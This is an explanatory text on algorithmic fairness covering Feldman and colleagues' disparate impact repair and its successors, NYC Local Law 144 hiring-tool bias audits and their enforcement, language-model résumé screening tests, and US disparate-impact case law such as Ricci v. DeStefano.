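The repair works on one attribute at a time. It finds each person's rank within their own group and replaces their original value with the value at that rank in a distribution common to all groups. For example, a woman who scored higher than 84 percent of women and a man who scored higher than 84 percent of men end up with the same score. After the repair, the groups have identical distributions of that attribute, so the attribute alone can't reveal anyone's group.

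Let F_x(y) be the share of group x with a value of y or less, which is the person's rank. The quantile function F_x⁻¹(u) runs the other way and gives the value at rank u. The repaired value is

ȳ = F_A⁻¹( F_x(y) )

where A is what Feldman and colleagues call the "median" distribution. Its value at each rank is the median of the groups' values at that rank:

F_A⁻¹(u) = median over all groups x of F_x⁻¹(u)

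For two groups, this is the point halfway between them. In the paper's invented example, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

| Position within own group | Woman's score | Man's score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the mean (16th percentile) | 450 | 350 | 400 |
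| At the mean (50th percentile) | 550 | 400 | 475 |
| One standard deviation above (84th percentile) | 650 | 450 | 550 |
| Two standard deviations above (98th percentile) | 750 | 500 | 625 |

(The paper gives the last row as the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations above the mean is about the 98th. At the 95th, scores of about 714 and 482 would both become 598.)

The median distribution is the one that requires the least total change. The measure of change here is the earthmover distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the smallest amount of work, in earth multiplied by distance, that turns one pile into the other. For a single attribute it equals the average gap between the values at the same rank:

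d(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ | F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u) | du

The distance is the sum of the gaps at each rank, so one can minimise it at each rank separately. The best target is the median of the groups' values. Suppose three groups have values of 50, 80 and 90 at some rank. A target of 80 requires a total movement of 40. Raising or lowering the target by 1 brings it closer to one group but further from the other two. With two groups, every target between them gives the same total. In the test-score example, the groups are about 150 points apart on this measure, so a halfway target moves each group about 75 points.

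The ranking does not have to use the protected attribute itself. Feldman and colleagues compare their method to a Texas law that admits the top ten percent of every high-school class to the state university. The law ranks pupils within their schools, and the school a pupil attends correlates with race.

### Partial repair

Full repair can make the data less useful for prediction, so Alice may prefer to go only part of the way. A parameter λ sets the amount, from 0 for the original data to 1 for full repair. There are two versions, which Feldman and colleagues call geometric and combinatorial. The geometric one works with values:

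repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

With λ = 0.5, the woman with 750 moves to 687.5 and the man with 500 to 562.5. The repair moves each group exactly the fraction λ of the earthmover distance to the median distribution and preserves the order of people within each group.

The combinatorial version works with ranks and uses only values that are valid for the attribute. Suppose the valid entries for years of education are 10, 12, 13 and 20, and full repair would move someone two steps down the list, from 20 to 12. Half repair moves the person one step, to 13. Half repair by value would give 16, which isn't on the list. Repair by rank can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Feldman and colleagues conjectured that the fairness of repair by rank changes steadily with λ.

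Neither version ties λ to an impact ratio. Suppose an employer in the test-score example hires everyone with a score above 550. With the original scores, it hires 50 percent of women and almost no men. With half repair, it hires 33 percent of women and 4 percent of men, a ratio of 0.11. At λ = 0.9, it hires 19 percent of women and 13 percent of men, and the ratio of 0.66 still fails the 80 percent rule.

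del Barrio and colleagues found a sharper form of the problem. Suppose one group's scores all lie between 100 and 110 and the other's between 200 and 210. After 90 percent of the repair by value, the ranges are 145 to 155 and 155 to 165. They still don't overlap, so anyone can tell the groups apart perfectly. The repair reduces the distance between the groups, but predictability depends on how far they overlap.

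Their alternative, random repair, gives each person the fully repaired record with probability λ and otherwise leaves the original. The total variation distance between the groups is at most 1 − λ. The bound in the previous section therefore guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8 when λ = 0.9, for any classifier that selects at least 40 percent of the minority. The drawback, as with random decisions, is that two people in the same group with identical original records can have different records after the repair.

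### The original experiments

Feldman and colleagues measured how much repair lowered utility on the three data sets from their certification experiments. They defined utility as 1 − BER, where the BER is now that of a classifier predicting the recorded outcome, so guessing scores 50 percent. All three data sets failed the 80 percent rule before repair, and repair could make each of them pass. On the Adult income data, full repair lowered utility only from about 74 to 72 percent. On the German credit data, it lowered utility from about 72 to 50 percent, so the classifier predicted credit no better than guessing.

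The researchers suspected that the credit decisions themselves were the cause, and noted that earlier fairness methods also deteriorated on the same data. This explains little, because full repair preserves each person's rank within their age group on every attribute, so information that separates good from bad borrowers of the same age should mostly survive. The result shows that a small loss on one data set does not mean the loss will be small on another.

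Repair by rank and repair by value gave similar results. Some partially repaired versions had a ratio above 1, meaning the classifier now favoured the minority. The researchers say these results should count as unfair to the majority. They also point out that lower accuracy may be desirable if the recorded outcomes came from discriminatory decisions.

To repair for race and sex together, the researchers treated white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women as four groups and ranked people within each. On the Adult data, utility fell about as much as it did when they repaired only the attribute with the larger loss, so the combined loss was less than the sum of the two separate losses. They attribute this partly to the size of the data set, which left enough people in every group. They reported the average of three ratios, each comparing one group with white men. That average can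 exceed 0.8 even when one group's ratio is below 0.8.

They also compared the repair with three earlier methods: a fair version of naive Bayes, a logistic regression with a penalty for prejudice, and a method that learns a new representation of the data. They measured fairness as 1 minus the difference in selection rates, rather than by the ratio of the rates. At any level of fairness, some repaired version of the data gave higher accuracy than the other methods. Part of this advantage did not come from the repair, because their logistic regression was already fairer and more accurate on the original data than the one in the earlier study. They thought this might be because they gave both outcomes equal weight in training.

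### Two scores that reveal the group together

The proof that full repair hides the group covers only a single attribute. When records have several attributes, Feldman and colleagues repair each one separately, so the proof does not guarantee that the repaired attributes hide the group when combined.

Suppose everyone takes a mathematics test and a verbal test, and each sex's scores on each test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every man has the same score on both tests, while every woman's verbal score is 100 minus her mathematics score. Men and women have identical distributions on each test, so the median distribution is the one they already have, and the repair changes nothing. Yet anyone who sees both scores can tell whether a person is a man or a woman, unless both scores are exactly 50.

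An employer could exploit this unintentionally with an ordinary hiring rule, such as adding the two scores and hiring everyone with a total above 140. It would hire the 30 percent of men who scored above 70 on both. It would hire no women, because their scores always add up to 100, so the ratio would be 0.

The certification test might not catch the problem either. A decision tree would learn to tell the two groups apart, but none of the three classifiers that Feldman and colleagues used would, because the groups have the same average on each test and their scores are spread symmetrically around it.

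Milder versions of this problem are common in real data, because attributes are often related differently in different groups. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, simulated 10,000 people with two attributes, the second of which rose with the first much more steeply in one group than in the other. Repairing the attributes separately brought the two groups' predictions closer, but one group still had far more very high predictions. Repairing them jointly made the two distributions of predictions nearly identical. They add that separate repair worked well on the data sets in the original paper.

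Separate repair needs attributes with many distinct values as well as an order. Johndrow and Lum point out that it leaves group differences in yes-or-no attributes unchanged, because it moves all the ones to a single new value and all the zeros to another. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women hold a driving licence, the same percentages will have the new value that stands for holding one. Very small groups are also hard to repair, because a handful of people are too few to show how values are distributed in their group.

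### Repairing whole records

Johndrow and Lum solve the yes-or-no problem by assigning ranks at random. In the licence example, with equal numbers of men and women, half of all applicants hold a licence, so the repaired data give one to everyone ranked above 0.5. Men with a licence each get a random rank between 0.4 and 1 among men, and the one in six who fall below 0.5 lose it. Women without a licence each get a random rank between 0 and 0.6 among women, and the one in six above 0.5 gain one. Half of each group then has a licence. Johndrow and Lum make 50 repaired data sets and average over them so that no one's prediction depends on a single draw.

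Johndrow and Lum remove the group information held in the relationships between attributes by repairing the attributes in sequence. They repair the first according to people's ranks within their group, the second according to ranks among people of the same group with the same repaired first attribute, and so on. Each step requires a statistical model of one attribute given all the earlier ones. If a model is poor, the repaired data retain information about the group, so Johndrow and Lum advise against automating the process. In the two-test example, people of the same group with the same mathematics score all have the same verbal score. Because they are tied, the method would replace their verbal scores with random numbers, which hides the group completely but also discards whatever the verbal test measured.

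Johndrow and Lum tried this on the COMPAS data, predicting which defendants in Broward County, Florida, the police would arrest again within two years. The protected attribute was race. The repair made the predictions nearly identical across races and barely changed their quality. The area under the curve, the chance that a model ranks a random person who was rearrested above one who was not, fell from 0.72 to 0.71. Other measures moved in both directions:

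| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly predicted to be rearrested, before repair | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| Wrongly predicted to be rearrested, after repair | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Predictions of rearrest that proved right, before repair | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Predictions of rearrest that proved right, after repair | 75% | 63% | 65% |

Johndrow and Lum argue that the arrest records are biased because the police stop and arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, so nobody can say how much of the original difference was real. This is their reply to a possible objection that the repair makes the tool worse for white defendants, which relies on trusting those records.

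del Barrio and colleagues, whose final version of 2019 lists Gordaliza first, extend the earthmover idea to whole records. Their tool is optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. The method matches members of one group with members of the other so that the total squared distance between their records is as small as possible. It then moves each matched pair to one point between them. If it matches a man who has 80 and 80 with a woman who has 60 and 40, both become 70 and 60. They now share an entire record, so no combination of attributes can tell them apart. When one group is larger, the meeting point lies closer to that group's records, and the smaller group moves further. The researchers prove an upper limit on the loss of accuracy that grows with the distance the records move, provided that the chance of success doesn't jump between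 similar records. This is their reason for choosing the common distribution that requires the least movement.

Repair is harder when groups differ in size, because one person may have to match several people in another group. The researchers tried splitting each person's record into several weighted versions, one for each match. They tested this on five numerical attributes of the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained the classifiers on unrepaired records and applied them to 2,500 repaired ones.

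| Classifier | Repair | Errors | Impact ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 20.6% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.56) |
| Logistic regression | Each attribute separately | 21.3% | 0.94 (0.84 to 1.04) |
| Logistic regression | Whole records, split | 20.8% | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) |
| Random forest | None | 16.8% | 0.48 (0.43 to 0.54) |
| Random forest | Each attribute separately | 21.5% | 1.09 (0.98 to 1.20) |
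| Random forest | Whole records, split | 20.5% | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.11) |

Separate repair comes close to parity here, so the gap between attributes did little harm on these data. Repairing whole records gave fewer errors and ratios closer to 1, but only when records were split. When the researchers gave each person a single repaired record, there were more errors than with separate repair (21.8 and 22.7 percent) and the ratios were no closer to 1. An employer has to give each applicant one answer, so the single-record version is probably more relevant.

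A matching also covers only the people in the sample, so a new applicant has no match. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends the method by interpolating smoothly between the matched points. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) proposes repairing the recorded outcome along with the attributes, which Feldman and colleagues had deliberately left unchanged. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) uses the impact ratio to compare several ways of computing the common distribution, and most of them improved the ratio. Methods that work directly on the sample tended to improve fairness more but lose more accuracy, while those based on neural networks kept the accuracy but left some of the disparity.

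### Repair in software and in later comparisons

Most people who use the repair today probably do so through the "disparate impact remover" in AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit. *AI Fairness 360* (2018) describes it as a method that edits attribute values while preserving the order within groups. A fact sheet in *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that version 0.6.1 accepts only a protected attribute with two values, although the original method allows more. The sheet also says, incorrectly, that the remover changes the labels; in fact, it leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged. The R package *fairmodels* includes the repair by value and illustrates it with age. Each person's age is changed, but the order of ages within each group stays the same. A repaired record therefore no longer describes anyone accurately, and a company that has to explain a rejection can't simply read the reasons from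 it.

Later comparisons are less encouraging than the original one. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, found that results changed noticeably depending on how they split the data into training and test sets. They concluded that such methods might be "more brittle than previously thought". Three of them had also designed the repair, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) reports that, of all the methods tested on three data samples, full repair gave the smallest difference between groups but also departed furthest from the original data. Predictions from the repaired data will therefore be inaccurate if the original data were accurate.

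The broadest test is by Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*. They ran the remover and six other methods on 136 combinations of data set and protected attribute, with five random splits of each, and trained 5,440 models. Many of the methods' effects on fairness or accuracy were 0.01 or less. Larger gains in fairness often came with a loss of accuracy, and no method was consistently best. The remover is not among the three methods that they say tended to rank well, but it may have been at a disadvantage because they turned categories into yes-or-no columns, which separate repair can't change. They also found that, for every method, the effect on one fairness measure depended heavily on how well the other attributes predicted the protected one. The certification test measures this predictability, so it may help judge whether a repair is likely to matter, even where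 it can't support a guarantee.

A company can easily assume, wrongly, that it meets the standard because it has run the remover. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents another toolkit, warns that misusing such software can produce "a flawed certification of algorithmic fairness".

### Knowing each person's group

The repair ranks each person within their group, so it needs to know the group of every new applicant as well as of everyone in the training data. Suppose Alice trains a classifier on the repaired test scores and it learns to hire everyone above 550. On repaired scores, it selects 16 percent of each sex. If she gives it applicants' original scores instead, it selects 50 percent of women and about 0.1 percent of men. Employers therefore have to ask all applicants which group they belong to, and some will not want to say. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) acknowledges that collecting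 this information may infringe privacy, but adds that this is hard to avoid.

The repair also treats people differently according to their group. A man and a woman who both scored 500 receive repaired scores of 625 and 437.5. Whether the law allows an employer to do this is a separate question, which many researchers have tried to avoid by using the protected attribute in training but not in the finished classifier.

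Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this compromise is worse than using group membership openly. They tested the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues on 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers had hired only on experience, and men averaged 11 years while women averaged 5. Women also tended to have longer hair. The classifier nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with too little.

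The same thing happened with real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. The programme had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers created discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's results to rejections. Adding the fairness constraint then turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose records looked more like men's.

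Like Menon and Williamson, Lipton and colleagues find that a classifier not allowed to use group membership can end up estimating it, and that separate cut-offs for each group are the most accurate choice. Wrong estimates harm people who are not typical of their group. Separate cut-offs also keep the order of applicants within each group, and an employer can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. In the admissions data, the group-blind method could not raise the ratio above 0.776, while separate cut-offs brought it close to 1 and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds a concern about incentives. A group-blind method might reach parity in admissions by favouring fields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over machine learning. Women who entered machine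 learning, a male-dominated field, would then be worse off for having done so.

This argument isn't aimed mainly at Feldman and colleagues' repair, which Lipton and colleagues list among the alternatives. The repair uses each person's actual group, so it doesn't involve guessing from hair length. But Lipton and colleagues' result raises the question of why anyone willing to use the group should alter the data at all. For a single score, repairing the data is equivalent to setting a separate cut-off for each group. A cut-off of 625 on the repaired scores selects exactly the same people as cut-offs of 750 for women and 500 for men on the original scores, and separate cut-offs are much easier to explain.

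Johndrow and Lum had already answered a version of this objection. One body can repair a data set and release it to many organisations. If the repair covers whole records, the guarantee holds for any model they build. Separate cut-offs cover only the decisions of the organisation that sets them, and they require distinct groups. To protect applicants from the effects of their parents' income, for example, a college would have to divide incomes into bands, and people near the edge of a band would be at an unfair disadvantage. When several protected attributes combine, some groups may be too small for reliable cut-offs.

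These replies don't address the loss of accuracy, but Agarwal and Deshpande show that it isn't inevitable. They construct a randomized repair that uses group membership, and prove that the best classifier on the repaired data is as accurate as the best classifier with equal selection rates on the original data. The proof assumes complete knowledge of how attributes, groups and outcomes are distributed, which a sample can't provide. Separate cut-offs are still simpler for a single employer with one tool and a few large groups, but repair makes more sense for someone who releases data without knowing who will use them.

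## Auditing hiring tools with the ratio

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to publish impact ratios for some of the software that helps them choose staff under Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer or employment agency may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates about the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

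The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains which software is covered. The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, label or recommendation, if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Software that only transcribes interviews is exempt.

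Whether a tool needs an audit therefore depends partly on how the employer uses it. Suppose two firms use the same résumé ranker. If one follows the ranking and the other gives it the same weight as a recruiter's opinion, only the first needs an audit. The vendor that built the ranker has no duties under the law.

### Two versions of the ratio

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in section 4(D). The city requires these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. The federal agencies do not require the combinations. With two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, a full audit has 23 ratios.

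For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of the whole sample. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median, and the impact ratio is

impact ratio = scoring rate of the group / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

This lets an auditor calculate a ratio without knowing the employer's cut-off. It amounts to assuming that the employer takes the top half of the applicants, and the answer can be very different from the employer's real ratio. Suppose a tool gives 100 men and 100 women these scores:

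| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 to 79 | 32 | 38 |
| 40 to 59 | 38 | 22 |
| Below 40 | 10 | 30 |

Half of the 200 applicants score 60 or more, so the median is just below 60. The scoring rate is 52 percent for men and 48 percent for women, and the audit reports a ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only people who score at least 80, the selection rates are 20 and 10 percent and the ratio is 0.50. If it rejects only people below 40, the rates are 90 and 70 percent and the ratio is 0.78. The tool passes the 80 percent rule at the median and fails it at both other cut-offs.

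A tool can also fail the 80 percent rule at the median score but pass it at the cut-off an employer uses. If the groups are the same size, the tool in the earlier table of cut-offs has a ratio of 0.67 at the median, but it passes when an employer selects 90 percent of the majority. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median an unrealistic choice and recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

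### Small groups and the missing pass mark

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The summary must then give the reason, the number of applicants in that category and their selection or scoring rate, so a reader can still calculate the missing ratio.

The department's invented examples show how awkward this exemption is. In the first, a tool screens the résumés of 2,571 people and selects 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their selection rate is 0.789 times that of white men, which is the only ratio below 0.8 in the example. The auditor could omit it because 17 people are only 0.7 percent of the data.

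In the second example, a tool scores 168 people for "culture fit". The auditor has to include the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4 percent of the data. Three of the four score above the median, so they are tied with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75. A minimum group size would prevent this if it were set as a number of people instead of a percentage.

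Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 complies and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Publication is meant to lead applicants to avoid employers with bad results, so that those employers look for better tools. This can work only if employers publish the audits and applicants can find them.

### How many employers publish

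When researchers first looked, few employers had published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

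These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, and the researchers call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

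Employers also have a reason to keep bad results to themselves. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting all year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiff. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down its report before their search began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may have removed the report because it stopped using the tool in New York.

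### What the published audits contain

The 18 reports included duplicates. The 13 distinct ones contained 386 ratios, and all but nine were at least 0.8, the threshold for passing the 80 percent rule. But auditors in the companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Selective publication most likely explains the difference, though the researchers could not prove it.

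In the largest study so far, Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports from 31 organisations. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

That looks much worse than nine ratios in 386 partly because the two studies count different things. If 2.3 percent of ratios are below 0.8 and these are spread randomly across audits, about two in five audits with 23 ratios each will contain at least one. The larger sample may explain some of the remaining difference.

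The group with the low rate also varied. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a ratio below 0.8, a non-white group had less than four-fifths of the white rate. In the rest, the researchers found no clear pattern in which group had the low rate or which group it was compared with.

Many of the audits had basic faults. In 54 percent, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Eighty-six percent of the audits omitted the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. In 62 percent, the researchers could not identify the job. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, even though an audit expires after a year.

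The worst problems involved test data, which an auditor may use when an employer has too few real results for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule doesn't define that term. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another report used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate, so neither audit could show how the tool treats people.

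Even so, some companies made large claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

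### Enforcement up to the end of 2026

The city relied on complaints to find violations, and few people complained. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

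City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The city had taken the company names from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all 32 had already published something, and the review could not detect employers that had published nothing.

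Timko and Schmidt describe the city's response in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.) The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the complaints process, check that employers renew their audits, and use the city's own technical experts.

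But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. This is a serious gap because applicants can hardly be expected to report violations. They seldom know whether a tool has scored them, and they know even less about how much weight the employer gave its output.

Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. Automated decisions are one of its priorities, and WilmerHale advises clients to list the hiring tools they use.

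### Vendors that aim for 0.8

Vendors were trying to meet the 80 percent rule before New York required anyone to publish a ratio. In 2020 Manish Raghavan, Solon Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and Karen Levy studied the public statements of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants. Some of these companies said they built a model, compared its results across groups, and changed the model or its data if the comparison showed adverse impact. Suppose a model that scores recorded interviews favors fast speech, and this lowers the ratio for one group to 0.7. The vendor can remove speaking speed from the model, retrain it and recalculate the ratio.

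This can be a sensible way to remove an input that has little to do with the job. Raghavan and Kim nevertheless distinguish between using a ratio to look back at an employer's decisions and using it as a target when building a model. A developer with a target has an incentive to meet it in whatever way is easiest. The developer also chooses the people on whom the ratio is calculated, and they may not resemble the buyer's applicants. A model adjusted until it reaches 0.81 on the developer's sample could easily fall below 0.8 with different applicants or a stricter cut-off. Raghavan and Kim point out that developers can test for much more than selection rates, because they have information that is no longer available once a dispute reaches court.

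Local Law 144 does not mention 0.8, but Wright and colleagues say that employers and developers still have strong reasons to aim for it, because ratios below it attract attention. Since 2020, some vendors have begun to commission and publish audits themselves, and employers can link to them.

Audit firms have also begun to automate the work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, present a program from their firm, Eticas, that runs the tests New York requires. The arithmetic is easy to automate, but they discuss difficulties that include the reliability of the data and which groups an audit includes.

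### Language models that screen résumés

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to rate or rank résumés, and researchers have tested such models with both invented and real applicants. Researchers can isolate the effect of a name by giving invented applicants résumés that are otherwise identical. If a model consistently prefers one of them, the name is the reason. AgentFairBench, described earlier, is a test of this kind. The ratio from such a test does not predict the ratio an employer would see, because real groups of applicants also differ in experience, education and the jobs they apply for.

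Researchers at Eightfold AI, a company that sells hiring software, used real applicants in 2025. They took about 10,000 recent pairs of a candidate and a job, and compared the company's own matching model with language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They calculated impact ratios from the sex and race that candidates had declared:

| | Eightfold's model | Best general language model |
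|---|---|---|
| Lowest ratio by race | 0.957 | 0.809 |
| Lowest ratio by race and sex combined | 0.906 | 0.773 |

This is closer to what an employer would experience, but it doesn't show why the language models had lower ratios. They may have reacted to names or other signs of race, or given more weight to qualifications that are less common in some groups. The company also had an interest in the result. Newer models have since replaced all the language models in the test, so an employer that uses a current model would need to calculate the ratio for its own applicants.

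### How to read a published audit

The first thing to check in an audit is whose applicants the figures describe. An employer that has never used a tool may post an audit based entirely on other employers' data. An employer that already uses the tool may post an audit of pooled data if it has contributed its own, but the rule sets no minimum share. Suppose one employer selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, and another selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The second employer's ratio is 0.40. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women are selected, so the ratio is 0.94, and both employers can publish that figure.

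Identical results in several employers' reports are a sign of pooling. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue, but could not confirm the cause. The dates an audit covers also matter. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor may leave out particular periods as long as the report discloses the omission.

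If the tool gives scores, the ratio uses the median score as the cut-off, so the reader needs to know the employer's real cut-off. An employer that interviews the top tenth of applicants should be able to supply the ratio for that tenth. If recruiters work down a ranked list until they have enough people, the cut-off is where they usually stop.

Readers of an audit also need to know which stage of hiring it covers. A "selected" applicant may only have advanced to an interview, and a ratio of 0.95 at that stage does not show who gets the job. JD Supra's *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026* advises large employers to make sure the audit matches how they use the tool, whether to screen, rank or recommend applicants.

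Missing group labels can matter more than any of this. In 83 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits more applicants had missing labels than known ones. Auditors leave these people out of the calculation. To see how much difference they could make, the researchers supposed that all x of them belonged to the group in question:

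lowest possible rate = selected / (applied + x)

highest possible rate = (selected + x) / (applied + x)

In the department's résumé example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people had no recorded race or sex. If all of them were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27 to 66 percent, and its ratio to the recorded white rate could be from 0.51 to 1.27. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the share of Black people among the 250 was the same as among everyone else, the ratio would be between 0.77 and 0.94, so it could still be below 0.8.

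In the published audits that reported how many labels were missing, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28 percent under the milder one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish such ranges, along with the selection rate for people whose group is unknown.

Finally, the reader should recalculate the ratios from the counts, dividing each group's rate by the highest rate, and calculate a confidence interval for any that matter. In the same example, the ratio of 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women has a 95 percent interval from about 0.44 to 1.40, so it is compatible with a severe disadvantage or a considerable advantage. The ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants is much stronger evidence of a real gap, because its interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.96, but a reader who looked only for ratios below 0.8 would miss it.

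## What a ratio below 0.8 means in law

A ratio below 0.8 helps a rejected applicant with the first step of a disparate-impact claim, but the employer can still win by showing that its procedure is job related. A Black applicant who failed the bus company's written test, where the ratio was 0.75, could very likely prove a disparate impact, because chance can hardly explain the gap. The outcome would then depend on whether the test predicts good driving. The interview had a lower ratio for Hispanic applicants, but chance could explain it, so a court might well reject a claim against the interview before the company had to show that the interview was job related.

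The Supreme Court has never set a numerical threshold for disparate impact. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, had applied for four promotions and lost each to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and let supervisors choose. The Court held that employees can bring disparate-impact claims against such subjective judgements as well as against tests. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, added that the disparity must be large enough to suggest that the practice caused it, and that the Court had never reduced this requirement to a "rigid mathematical formula". She noted in a footnote that the 80 percent rule had drawn technical criticism and had served courts only as a rule of thumb.

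A ratio above 0.8 doesn't protect an employer from a lawsuit either. Section 4(D) describes how federal agencies will generally react, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. In *Jones*, the Boston officers proved a disparate impact with a ratio of 0.99. Even a ratio of 1 doesn't defeat a claim of disparate treatment. A firm that hires men and women at the same rate still breaks the law if it rejects one woman because of her sex. The Supreme Court said in *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978) that a racially balanced workforce does not excuse specific acts of discrimination.

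### The exam results New Haven discarded

An employer that finds a low ratio may want to fix it, but the fix can itself be discrimination. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), over the firefighters' exams that Feldman and colleagues later used as a data set. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters written and oral exams for promotion, with these results:

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed | Ratios to the white rate (Black, Hispanic) |
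|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0.54, 0.34 |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0.59, 0.59 |

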